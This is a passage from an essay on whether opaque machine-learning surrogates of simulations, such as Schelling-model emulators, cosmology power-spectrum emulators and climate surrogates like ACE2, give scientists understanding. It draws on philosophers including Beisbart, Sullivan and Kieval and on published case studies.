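Beisbart's analysis is the most systematic. He combines several existing theories of understanding and concludes that a person understands why something happened when five conditions hold:

1. There is an explanation. It must be an argument that leads to the outcome, it must contain something like a law, a cause, a mechanism or a widely applicable pattern of reasoning, and it must leave out irrelevant information.
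2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. The person accepts it.
4. The person can draw inferences from it, for example about what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.
5. The person has good reason to accept it.

He then considers a scientist who predicts an event, such as the weather, using an ordinary network with little knowledge of the subject built in. Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast weather across the globe using almost no meteorology, and came close to the accuracy of a leading European model. If such a network correctly forecasts a storm, does the scientist understand why the storm came?

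Beisbart rewrites the network's forecast as an argument: the atmosphere is now in a certain state, it changes as the network's function f describes, and so there will be a storm. The statement about f is not a known law, and it names no causes. It might break down into statements that do name causes, but the scientist doesn't know whether it does. A physics-based simulation of the weather also takes far more steps than anyone can follow, but its builders know that it relies on the equations of fluid motion, which explain many other things too. Beisbart therefore argues that the real obstacle is the lack of a description of what the network does in terms of air, heat and pressure, not the fact that its calculations can't be followed.

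The other conditions mostly fail because this one does. A scientist can accept that the network contains some correct explanation, much as she can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the place herself. But she can't state the explanation or reason from it. She could change the inputs and let the network calculate what would have happened, but Beisbart thinks this ability belongs to the scientist and the computer together, and that the question was whether the scientist understands.

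The same analysis gives a different result for a surrogate, although Beisbart does not carry it out himself. Suppose a surrogate of Schelling's model predicts that 80 percent of the average agent's neighbours will be of its own kind. The argument is that the settings have certain values and the simulator returns roughly f̂(x) at those settings, so the result will be about 80 percent. The statement about f̂ is much better supported than its counterpart for the weather, because researchers can test it at any setting. They therefore have good reason to accept it and can estimate its likely error. But it includes nothing about agents moving, so it doesn't explain the 80 percent any better than f explains the storm.

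Someone who also knows the rules can meet all five conditions. She can say that each move makes other agents discontented, and work out that a lower demand for similar neighbours would weaken the effect. Beisbart remarks that scientists may have an independent explanation of what a network predicts, but that this explanation does not come from the network. Scientists who use a surrogate are usually in this position. Even the rules don't explain by themselves why segregation rises so steeply, and Schelling needed experiments and careful thought to work out the explanation.

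A surrogate may describe a system at a more useful level of detail than the simulator does. Beisbart points out that a weather network's output is a long list of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the fact that there was a storm. Similarly, a run of Schelling's model records where every counter went, but very little of this is needed to explain why the city is segregated. A surrogate that predicts the share of like neighbours already describes the overall pattern. If researchers managed to extract a short formula from it, they might explain that pattern more clearly than a complete record of moves could.

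### Is a good link enough?

Beisbart disagrees with Sullivan about link uncertainty. He argues that strong evidence of a network accurately tracking correlations would reduce the uncertainty without showing that the network contains any explanation. For example, a surrogate could be a table that lists the simulator's result for every setting anyone will ever ask about. Its link to the simulator would be perfect, but people could study it for years without learning why the results come out as they do.

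Sullivan could answer that such a table is a black box at the highest level, where she also denies that much understanding is possible. So she and Beisbart disagree only about whether scientists learn enough about a network to gain understanding from it by knowing how they trained it and testing which inputs matter. For surrogates, Beisbart seems to be right, since a correct ranking of the inputs to Schelling's model leaves out the feedback between moves.

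Sullivan's argument works better for the other link, between Schelling's model and real cities. If good evidence connects Schelling's preferences to real moves, and a surrogate reproduces his model closely, then the surrogate's opacity is no further obstacle to using its results about real cities. The rules provide the explanation and the survey provides the evidence, so the researcher needs only the numbers from the surrogate.

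### Changing the inputs many times

Beisbart's negative verdict is about a single prediction. He agrees that scientists can learn something explanatory by running a network many times with different inputs. His main example is a random forest that Knüsel and Baumberger describe, trained on records of monthly temperatures and of the influences that warm or cool the planet. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human influences, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause.

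The inference requires that the model tracks the real relationship between input and outcome, and that no cause left out of the model changes along with the input. Beisbart warns that scientists can rarely be sure of the second condition without already knowing a good deal about the explanation. A simple physical equation also shows that warming disappears without human influences, and Buijsman and Durán similarly question whether anyone could trust the random forest's answer without such a transparent model to compare it with.

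Philosophers have usually discussed this method for other kinds of models, but it suits surrogates better. Researchers can measure whether a surrogate tracks the simulator, and hidden causes are not a worry because, as with parameter rankings, researchers set every input themselves. The simulator itself is the transparent model that Buijsman and Durán ask for. Beisbart makes part of this point about a cosmology emulator that Meskhidze describes. He finds it plausible that the network tracks the right relationship because it learned from accurate simulations.

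The researcher still gains only a modest understanding. Beisbart notes that the random forest identifies a cause of warming but not the mechanism by which greenhouse gases raise temperatures. Parameter rankings do not provide mechanisms either.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science often separate the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. Beisbart places his five conditions in the context of justification, and cites Eamon Duede for the point that deep networks are uncontroversially useful in discovery. Even an idea that came to a scientist in a dream can be a good one, as long as she tests it properly afterwards.

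Testing a hypothesis properly is often the slow part. If a network trained on health records links a marker to a disease, researchers may need years of further studies to check the link. A hypothesis from a surrogate is usually much easier to check, at least as a claim about the simulator. At the pace of the Schelling study by Saves and colleagues, a million simulator runs would take about four years. A researcher might instead use a surrogate to search a million settings for an unexpected result, such as a mixed city where residents demand many neighbours of their own kind, and then run the simulator fifty times in that region in less than two hours. If those runs confirm the result, the evidence for it comes from the simulator, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read the surrogate.

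This is probably the best defence of opaque surrogates. It holds only if the researcher makes the confirming runs, and it doesn't cover results the surrogate missed. If the surrogate wrongly predicts nothing interesting in some region, the researcher will have no reason to look there. The confirming runs also show only how the simulator behaves, and someone still has to work out why.

### Understanding as a skill

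Some philosophers think the discussion relies too heavily on explanation. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) proposes that people have pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their purposes, and if they deserve credit for acquiring those skills. Stuart requires credit to exclude mere abilities, such as the eyesight needed to see an X-ray image. Finding tumours in the image is a skill that a radiologist has learned with effort.

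Stuart thinks that current AI systems can't have this understanding themselves because they aren't responsible for what they can do, but that people can gain it by using AI as a tool. Someone who learns to use a tool well understands what can be done with it, and through that understands whatever the tool is for, whether a real or theoretical system. He also argues that explanatory understanding often depends on practical skill, since someone who can repeat a correct explanation but can't use it hasn't grasped it.

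A surrogate suits this kind of learning because it responds immediately. A city planner could practise on a surrogate of Schelling's model, adjusting density and tolerance, until she can produce a mixed city whenever she wants and guess the effect of a change before making it. On Stuart's account, she would have pragmatic understanding of the surrogate and, through it, of Schelling's model. Whether she also has pragmatic understanding of a real city depends on how well Schelling's model represents one. Beisbart considers a scientist who similarly learns to anticipate a network's outputs, and thinks this would count as objectual understanding at most.

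The two accounts don't really conflict, since Stuart doesn't claim that having a skill is the same as having an explanation. But he holds that a skill is better developed the more robust it is when circumstances change, and by that standard the planner's skill is fragile. If the rule for how agents move changes, the surrogate's predictions will still match the planner's old intuitions. Someone who had spent the same time watching agents move would at least know which step had changed. One could test how much difference this makes by training one group on a surrogate and another on the simulator, then asking both to predict what happens under the new rule.

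### Does a network represent anything?

All these positions assume that a network is in some sense a model *of* something. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, defends that assumption by comparing networks with toy models, the highly simplified models scientists use to study complicated things. Schelling's checkerboard hardly resembles a city, since moving costs nothing and residents care only about how many of their neighbors are like them. If a model had to resemble its target to represent it, the checkerboard could not represent a city.

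Sullivan prefers James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target if people have a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. In Schelling's model, mild preferences inevitably lead to segregation. The key turns this into the weaker claim that a real city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation. Nguyen also compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with one in inverted colours. The inverted one looks less like him, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. Similarly, the network that classifies moles receives images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and Sullivan sees no problem as long as people can translate its results back into claims about moles, even if its individual weights have no meaning.

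In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval replies that people don't use networks the way they use toy models. Scientists who reason with Schelling's model take a counter to stand for a household and an empty square for a vacant home, and they think about how these parts interact. Users of a network don't interpret its insides this way. They infer something about the target directly from the output. Kieval argues that if such inference is enough for representation, the notion risks becoming trivial, and if it isn't, a great many successful scientific tools represent nothing.

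Kieval looks for a solution in how people design networks. Some builders use their knowledge of a subject to restrict what a network can learn. AlphaFold 2, for instance, includes constraints that push its estimated distances between a protein's building blocks to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation. Even if nobody can interpret the trained weights, scientists have some reason to think that the network has captured real structure in its target, and a stronger reason than they would have with an off-the-shelf network.

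Neither Sullivan nor Kieval applies these ideas to surrogates, but the key for translating from surrogate to simulator is about as simple as such a key can be. An output of 0.8 means that the simulator would return about 0.8. Translating from the simulator to a city is the hard step. A real city with those preferences may not end up with 80 percent like neighbours, so the surrogate's user has to be as cautious as Schelling's readers.

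Kieval's argument about design matters less within a surrogate's tested range, where researchers can measure its errors and don't need indirect reasons to trust it. It matters more outside that range, or when the simulator is too slow to run again. It also gives a reason to prefer some surrogates to others. A network that maps five settings to a final share of like neighbours has no part that represents a household or a move. In the graph-based surrogate of Schelling's model, each node represents an agent and each link represents a relation between neighbours. A researcher can therefore interpret those parts as Schelling interpreted his counters, even though the weights that determine an agent's next move from its neighbourhood remain unreadable.

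## What have surrogates taught cosmologists and climate scientists?

Many of the arguments so far relied on small models. Cosmologists and climate scientists use surrogates in actual research, so their experience is better evidence of when a surrogate aids understanding. Cosmologists mostly replace simulations of gravity, which rest on a well-tested theory. Climate scientists replace simulations that have many uncertain parts, and they often want to learn about a climate that nobody has observed.

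### The Cosmic Emulator

Galaxies gather in clusters and filaments. Cosmologists summarise this clumping with the matter power spectrum, which shows how strongly the density of matter varies at each length scale. On the largest scales, they can calculate it with fairly simple mathematics. On smaller scales, gravity has pulled matter into dense structures and that mathematics no longer works, so they use N-body simulations. These fill a box with particles, each representing a huge quantity of dark matter, and repeatedly calculate the gravity between the particles and move them accordingly.

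The curve depends on quantities such as the total amount of matter. Cosmologists infer these quantities largely by predicting the curve for one set of values, comparing it with the observed curve, and repeating this with new values tens or hundreds of thousands of times. *The Coyote Universe II* (Heitmann, Higdon and colleagues, 2009) estimated that one accurate simulation took about 20,000 processor-hours. At that rate, 20,000 simulations would occupy a cluster of 2,048 processors for about 20 years.

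They therefore designed a surrogate, the Cosmic Emulator, with five parameters:

- the amount of matter of all kinds
- the amount of ordinary matter, which makes up stars, gas and planets
- the spectral index, which sets how the strength of the ripples in the early universe varied with their size
- the pressure of dark energy relative to its density, written w, which affects how the expansion of the universe speeds up
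- σ₈ ("sigma eight"), the clumpiness of matter today on scales of roughly 37 million light years

Heitmann and colleagues chose 37 sets of values by Latin hypercube sampling, whereas even a sparse grid would have taken 243. After rescaling the spectra, they wrote each one as

spectrum ≈ average spectrum + c₁·φ₁ + c₂·φ₂ + … + c₅·φ₅

The φs are five fixed curves found by principal component analysis, and only their weights, c₁ to c₅, depend on the cosmological parameters. A Gaussian process learns how the weights vary with those parameters, which is much easier than learning a whole curve.

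The team first tested the method on HALOFIT, an existing formula for the spectrum that was accurate to 5 or 10 percent at best but ran almost instantly. On ten new sets of parameters, the surrogate's errors were all below 1 percent. This result shows only that 37 examples are enough to learn a function shaped like HALOFIT, though it is often quoted as the emulator's accuracy.

In *The Coyote Universe III*, Lawrence, Heitmann and colleagues (2009) replaced the formula with nearly 1,000 N-body simulations, which took about a million processor-hours and six months. They compared the surrogate with simulations of a standard cosmology kept out of the fitting, and the error rose slightly above 1 percent in only one part of the range. They also left out each of six of the 37 models in turn and rebuilt the surrogate from the other 36. Errors were again mostly within 1 percent, although all six models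 lay well inside the sampled ranges. *The Coyote Universe Extended* (2013) reports errors of about 5 percent near the edges for a later version with a wider range.

The emulator also helped cosmologists see what they could learn from the spectrum. Heitmann and colleagues used it to vary one parameter at a time at three stages of cosmic history, which would otherwise have taken 20 more simulations and about 400,000 processor-hours. The amount of ordinary matter made little difference to the spectrum, so measuring the spectrum more precisely would probably not narrow the estimate of that amount further. Like any parameter ranking, this result depends on the range tested, which other observations had already narrowed to about 9 percent. On smaller scales the spectrum carried a lot of information about σ₈ and w, but different combinations of parameters could have similar effects. Cosmologists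 need to know about this equifinality before choosing what to observe.

These plots are easy to misread because raising the amount of matter in the emulator also changes the expansion rate. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, tightly fix a ratio of distances, and the team adjusted the present expansion rate in every model to match it. The extended version made the expansion rate a separate input, so users could vary it independently of the amount of matter.

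### What PkANN changed

Agarwal, Abdalla and colleagues (2013), in *PkANN*, used a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. They extended the predictions further back in time and added a sixth parameter, the total mass of the three kinds of neutrino, which the original Cosmic Emulator had assumed to be zero. Neutrinos are light, fast particles that stream out of small clumps and so weaken them, so the spectrum can be used to estimate neutrino mass.

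The network was small by current standards. It had seven inputs (the six parameters and the time), one layer of 70 units, and 50 outputs along the curve, for a total of about 4,100 weights. With more than 70 units, it fitted the training set better but did worse on other simulations. Agarwal and colleagues trained 16 networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions. They needed 250 cosmologies to build this emulator, compared with 37 for the Cosmic Emulator. They tested it on another 330, and every prediction was within 0.5 percent of the simulations.

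However, they estimated that PkANN was accurate overall to only about 5 percent, and to 10 percent for the heaviest neutrinos in the recent universe. This larger error came from the simulations. Their grid was too coarse, which weakened the clumping by up to 5 percent at the smallest scales, and they left out most of the ways in which neutrinos themselves clump. PkANN matched its simulations more closely than the Cosmic Emulator matched its own, but it was less accurate at predicting the spectrum that a better simulation would produce. Cosmologists may need an accuracy of 0.5 percent to work out how the masses of the three neutrinos are ordered, and although PkANN matches its simulations that closely, the simulations themselves are not that accurate.

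PkANN's curves also have a feature that the team itself introduced. Changing the amount of matter, the spectral index or w makes the curve rise or fall, yet the curves all meet near one length scale. Agarwal and colleagues explain that this meeting point, which looks like a discovery about gravity, follows directly from adjusting the expansion rate to match the microwave background, as the earlier team had done. The explanation came from knowing how the researchers set up the simulations, and nobody could have found it in the network's weights.

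### Why is matter distributed as it is?

Neither surrogate contains a law of gravity, and the teams that built them doubted that such tools could give scientific understanding. Meskhidze (2021) argues in *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* that they can, and that nobody should regard them as black boxes in this setting.

She uses the philosopher Robert Batterman's distinction between asking why something happened in a particular case and why things of that kind happen in many different circumstances. Cosmologists can ask why structures form in universes with many different parameter values. Structures form because gravity amplifies small differences in the density of matter. Simple theory and N-body simulations both show this, and a surrogate adds nothing to the explanation.

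Cosmologists can also ask why matter in our universe is distributed as it is. On Meskidze's account, the answer includes the values of the cosmological parameters. Cosmologists find those values by comparing observations with predictions for a huge number of possible universes, which they can't do with simulations alone. The surrogate fills in the results between simulations, which is a limited and well-understood task.

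One objection is that gravitational theory, rather than the surrogate, provides the explanation. If computers were fast enough to run every simulation directly, cosmologists would arrive at the same parameter values and give the same explanation without mentioning a surrogate. The parameter values also explain nothing without a theory of how matter with those properties behaves.

This objection seems right about what the explanation contains. But cosmologists also need evidence for an explanation, and surrogates help them get it, much as telescopes do. So Meskhidze is right that surrogates help to answer her question, as long as this doesn't mean that surrogates contain the answer. The need for evidence also fits Beisbart's view that a person needs good reasons to accept an explanation.

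Her answer also works better for some parameters than for others. The total amount of matter is a cause of the clumping, since more matter means stronger gravity. But σ₈ measures how clumpy matter is today, so explaining the clumpiness by saying that σ₈ is about 0.8 nearly repeats the observation.

### Surrogates of whole universes

The Cosmic Emulator and PkANN predict a summary curve. In 2019, Siyu He, Yin Li, Shirley Ho and others published a network that predicts the large-scale structure itself, as Kavli IPMU's *AI learns to model our Universe* reports. The network also worked for cosmological parameters far outside its training data, which the Simons Foundation's *The First AI Simulation of the Universe is Fast and Accurate* calls highly unexpected and a mystery.

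Jamieson, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Simple lessons from complex learning*, examined what a later network of this kind had learned. They trained it on ordinary simulations, which start from random ripples, and tested it on simple cases that physicists can solve exactly or nearly so, such as a single wave or a perfectly round region. The network did well on these cases, though they look nothing like the training data. It failed completely when the starting motions ran across the direction of the waves instead of along it, which never happened in training.

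These results suggest that the network did more than memorize examples, since it could handle a single wave after training only on mixtures of waves. They also help explain how it coped with unfamiliar parameters, because a network that has learned how waves of matter combine could plausibly do so. Its understanding of gravity is still partial, since gravity also acts on sideways motions. The researchers could identify both the success and the failure because they knew the right answers from theory.

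Some cosmologists have gone back to surrogates that people can read. In *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum* (2024), Bartlett, Kammerer and colleagues used symbolic regression to find a formula with a typical error of 0.2 percent, and gave physical interpretations of several of its terms. The formula is easier to use than the standard equations, but those equations already describe the linear spectrum, so it doesn't reveal a new mechanism.

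Predictions get harder on smaller scales, where gas cools, stars explode and black holes heat their surroundings. Simons Foundation's *Taking a Fresh Look at the Cosmos* (2023) describes the CAMELS project, whose researchers found that simulations of galaxy formation disagree because they make different assumptions about these processes. The team simulated a very large number of universes under different assumptions, then used machine learning to average over them when estimating quantities such as the amount of dark matter. This is a sensible way to measure dark matter without knowing exactly how galaxies form, but the trained model leaves out, by design, the differences that someone studying galaxy formation would most want to understand.

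Cosmologists tend to distinguish faster computation from physical insight. Lucie-Smith (2024), in *Explainable deep learning models for cosmological structure formation*, lists emulators as a way to speed up known physical models and treats extracting new physical knowledge from a network as a separate, open question.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, suggest that astronomers could come to accept opaque networks, as they did simulations, if they develop shared standards for testing them. Two decades ago, they write, some astronomers dismissed people who relied on simulations as not doing real theory, but simulations are now a legitimate part of the field. They also write that physicists already know the forces at work in a galaxy, and that understanding how galaxies evolve means grasping how their behaviour emerges from those forces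 and what path a galaxy took. If so, identifying gravity as the cause is only the start of an explanation, and a fast surrogate might help researchers explore the rest. Surrogates have so far helped much more with measuring parameters than with explanation.

### Replacing one process in a climate model

Some climate scientists use a neural network as a surrogate for one slow part of a climate model and leave the rest of the physics in place, while others replace the whole model.

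A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres across, much too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. One remedy is to run a small cloud simulation inside every cell, in steps of about 20 seconds, and pass its average back to the global model, but this is extremely slow. In 2018 Pierre Gentine and colleagues trained neural networks on one simulated year of such a model, replaced the cloud simulations with them, and compared the result with a second simulated year. The new version agreed well with the original and ran ten times faster.

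Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, used this case to work out what happens to understanding. They judged it by five criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Effect of using networks for clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Scientists can manipulate the model and learn to anticipate its behaviour | Lower, or at least no higher |
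| Representational accuracy | The model captures the physical processes at work | Lower |
| Empirical accuracy | The outputs match observations | Similar, but for longer simulated periods |
| Physical consistency | The outputs obey background knowledge, such as conservation laws | Lower |
| Domain of validity | Scientists know where the model stops being reliable | Probably worse |

The fourth row matters a good deal for climate because the networks did not guarantee that energy and moisture were conserved. Gentine and colleagues thought this might be acceptable in a weather forecast, but not in a climate prediction, which covers decades. The last row reflects the training data, which came from an imaginary planet covered entirely by ocean. Nobody knew whether the networks would handle clouds over land or in a warmer world.

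Jebeile and colleagues also applied the criteria to an older technique that uses no neural networks. For its national climate scenarios, Switzerland corrected the output of regional models using records from 1981 to 2010, including temperatures from 85 weather stations. If a model's hottest days were two degrees too cool in that period, the method adds two degrees to the hottest days in the model's projections. The method assumes the model's errors will stay the same for the rest of the century. It also tends to exaggerate temperature changes high in the Alps and dampen them in the valleys, for no straightforward physical reason.

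Much like the networks, the older method therefore improves the match with observations but does worse on the other criteria. Jebeile and colleagues conclude that understanding comes in degrees and that machine learning is not a radical break. Their conclusion is convincing for the cases they chose, where most of the physics remains in the model. It is less reassuring for a network that replaces the whole model, because no equations for wind or heat remain to make up for what the network lacks.

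Their low mark for intelligibility is also questionable. They measure intelligibility by how many what-if questions a model lets people answer correctly, and people can ask more of these questions with a model that runs ten times faster. But the answers have to be right, and Gentine's team had not manipulated the networks to check whether they were.

### Warming with and without human influence

Knüsel and Baumberger's random forest, which needed human influences to reproduce the observed warming, learned from the climate record and was not meant to speed up a simulator. In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) rate models on representational accuracy, representational depth, and graspability. Simple climate models are the easiest to grasp, and the most detailed ones do best on accuracy and depth.

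A random forest offers little depth of understanding because it contains no mechanism. It is still suited to the question of whether human influence made a difference to past warming, especially if the record goes back to a time when that influence was small, because its training data then include conditions close to a world without human influence.

A random-forest surrogate of a climate model predicts by averaging results from its training data, so it can't predict a month warmer than the warmest one in that data, however high the carbon dioxide input. It would therefore be useless for predicting warming beyond that range, whereas a physicist who knows why carbon dioxide warms the planet could still do so.

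### Surrogates of the whole atmosphere

Several teams have trained networks to stand in for a whole model of the atmosphere. These networks often learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model, so they are fitted partly to real weather and not only to a simulator's output.

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the best-known climate surrogates. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2025) report in *ACE2* that the model has 450 million adjustable parameters, moves forward six hours at a time, and simulates about 1,500 years in a day of computing. Given the sea-surface temperatures and carbon dioxide level, it reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño and the global temperature trend of the past 80 years. But its responses were not entirely realistic when the researchers changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately.

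A likely reason is that two variables changed together, as the amounts of catalyst and reactant always did in the chemistry example. Over the past 80 years the oceans warmed while carbon dioxide rose, so the record contains little information about the effect of either alone.

NeuralGCM, from Google, keeps more of the physics by calculating large-scale air movements with standard physical equations and using neural networks for the rest, including clouds. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, found that it competed with the best forecasting systems and that, when given sea temperatures, it tracked the climate over several decades. They acknowledged that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

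In *The equilibrium response of atmospheric machine-learning models to uniform sea surface temperature warming*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran a standard test on three such models, including ACE2 and NeuralGCM. They warmed the whole ocean surface by the same amount and compared the responses with those of a physics-based model. The machine-learning models captured the change in rainfall fairly well, but some got other changes wrong, including how much the land warmed and how much energy escaped to space. These errors are serious because the balance of energy at the top of the atmosphere determines how much the planet warms.

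Rackow and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested three learned weather models on a simulated future 2.9 degrees warmer than today. All three still made skilful forecasts, but two drifted towards the cooler climate they had trained on.

A small, steady drift may hardly matter for a weather forecast and yet ruin a climate projection. If a model takes six-hour steps and each step cools the planet by 0.0001 degrees too much, the error is 0.004 degrees after ten days and about 1.5 degrees after ten years, unless something in the model counteracts it. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) add in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that short forecasts depend mostly on the present state of the atmosphere, while long projections depend on feedbacks. When sea ice melts, for example, the darker water absorbs more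 sunlight and melts more ice. Learned models do not represent such feedbacks explicitly.

### Do learned weather models follow the physics?

Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic meteorological experiments with well-understood results on Huawei's Pangu-Weather network. In one, they added a steady source of heat in the tropics, and the network produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. In another, a small disturbance on the winter jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. In a third, low-pressure areas over the Atlantic developed into hurricanes, but not when the researchers removed the moisture from the air. This is correct, since hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour.

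None of the test situations resembled the training data, so the tests are good evidence that the network learned more than which weather maps usually follow which. Based on the results, Hakim and Masanam recommend using the network to test hypotheses quickly.

The same network, Pangu-Weather, failed a different test in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023). Tiny changes to the starting conditions of a physics-based model grow very quickly at first, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. In Pangu-Weather they did not, so a scientist who relied on it would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the changes were as large as today's measurement errors, the network behaved much like a physics-based model.

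Passing the four classic tests therefore doesn't justify using a surrogate for every other purpose. Causal abstraction leads to the same conclusion, because it covers only a chosen set of interventions.

Extreme events raise a similar problem. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained a weather network on data without the strongest hurricanes (categories 3 to 5). Its general forecasts were as accurate as before, so an average score for global weather would not have revealed that it could not forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network had some skill at forecasting them there, so it could apply what it learned in one ocean to another.

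### A linear formula against a large network

Other surrogates predict the average climate directly from emissions, without simulating the weather. Their builders often compare them on ClimateBench, a shared set of test problems. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, used it to test a very simple emulator based on pattern scaling. This method assumes that each place changes in proportion to the global average temperature. If a region warms one and a half times as fast as the planet, two degrees of global warming means three degrees there.

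The linear method beat ClimaX, a network with 100 million parameters, on three of the four climate variables, including temperature and rainfall. The temperature result was not very surprising, since scientists already knew that local warming closely follows global warming. Rainfall is less regular, and Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the networks had fitted noise.

The climate varies by chance from year to year and decade to decade, so two runs of the same climate model with the same emissions give different weather. ClimateBench used the average of three runs as the right answer. That average keeps about 58 percent of the random variation of a single run, and a flexible network can learn the remaining noise as if it were a response to emissions. When researchers averaged 50 runs, which leaves about 14 percent, the linear method was still better for temperature, but a deep-learning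 method could now beat it for rainfall.

Pattern scaling is the clearest case in climate science of people learning something from a readable surrogate. Its success shows that local temperature change is close to proportional to global change over the range of emissions tested, and anyone can check what that implies for a particular region. The result for rainfall suggests that its response isn't linear. But pattern scaling doesn't explain why one region warms faster than another, which still requires physics.

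### Sixty papers and two uses

Schmidt and colleagues went through all 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by 15 June 2026 to see how researchers had used it. Of these, 33 only mentioned it, 12 used it for comparisons, eight introduced new models, and five were reviews. The remaining two used ACE2 to produce new knowledge.

Chien, Barnes and Maloney used ACE2 to study how tropical cyclones form. Meteorologists suspected a connection with Kelvin waves, which are large disturbances that travel east along the equator, but the record of observed storms is short. The researchers found a more robust relationship by analysing ACE2's output instead of observations. In an earlier paper, they had checked that ACE2 reasonably represented how cyclone formation depends on surrounding conditions. Paciorek and Cooley used very large numbers of simulated years to estimate how often extremely rare heat and rainfall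 occur.

The count of two out of 60 is a little harsh. ACE2's paper came out only in 2025, and the earlier cyclone paper, which Schmidt and colleagues counted as a comparison, was a necessary step. Both studies used the surrogate to get a much larger sample of the present climate than observations provide, which suits a fast model trained on the recent past. The study of extremes is the riskier of the two, given what happened to the weather network trained without strong hurricanes.

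Schmidt and colleagues attribute the low uptake mostly to a gap between machine-learning researchers, who usually start from a prediction task and try to top a ranking, and climate scientists, who start from a question, such as how wind power will fare in a certain region. A surrogate that predicts daily averages may rank first and still be useless to someone who needs hourly winds. Like Parker, they recommend judging a surrogate by whether it is adequate for a stated purpose.

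### Settled equations and interpolation

The difference between cosmology and climate science comes partly from the theory. Large-scale structure depends almost entirely on gravity, and by 2009 Heitmann's team had shown that different simulation settings gave the same spectrum to within about 1 percent. An emulator that agrees with the simulation therefore probably agrees with the physics. Agreement with a climate model gives less assurance of this, because scientists still disagree about how to represent clouds, and a surrogate that copied one model perfectly would also copy its mistakes about them.

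The task matters at least as much. Cosmologists chose the ranges of their five parameters to surround the values that earlier observations allowed, so the true values almost certainly lie inside those ranges. They can also check a doubtful prediction by running another simulation with the same parameters. Predicting a world three degrees warmer requires going outside the historical record. If the surrogate learned from that record, no simulator can settle what it should have predicted. Researchers can only compare it with physics-based models, which differ among themselves.

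Neither advantage holds throughout its field. Cosmologists lose the first when they study galaxies, as the CAMELS simulations show, and Jamieson and colleagues found that a network trained on gravity alone failed on some sideways motions. Climate scientists can rely on interpolation when they study the present climate, as in the cyclone study, but interpolation can also fail without any warming. Schmidt and colleagues worry that in regions with few weather stations, many of them in the Global South, a surrogate trained on biased or patchy data may repeat or even worsen the errors while seeming to fill the gap.

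Climate scientists can sometimes train a surrogate on simulations of warmer climates so that it has to interpolate rather than extrapolate. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2025) connected ACE2 to a simple ocean model and trained it on physics-based simulations with one, two and four times the present level of carbon dioxide. It accurately predicted the settled climate at three times the present level, including the patterns of warming and rainfall. But when the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere reached its new state much too fast and violated the conservation of energy. The training data included the climates before and after that change, but not the years in between.
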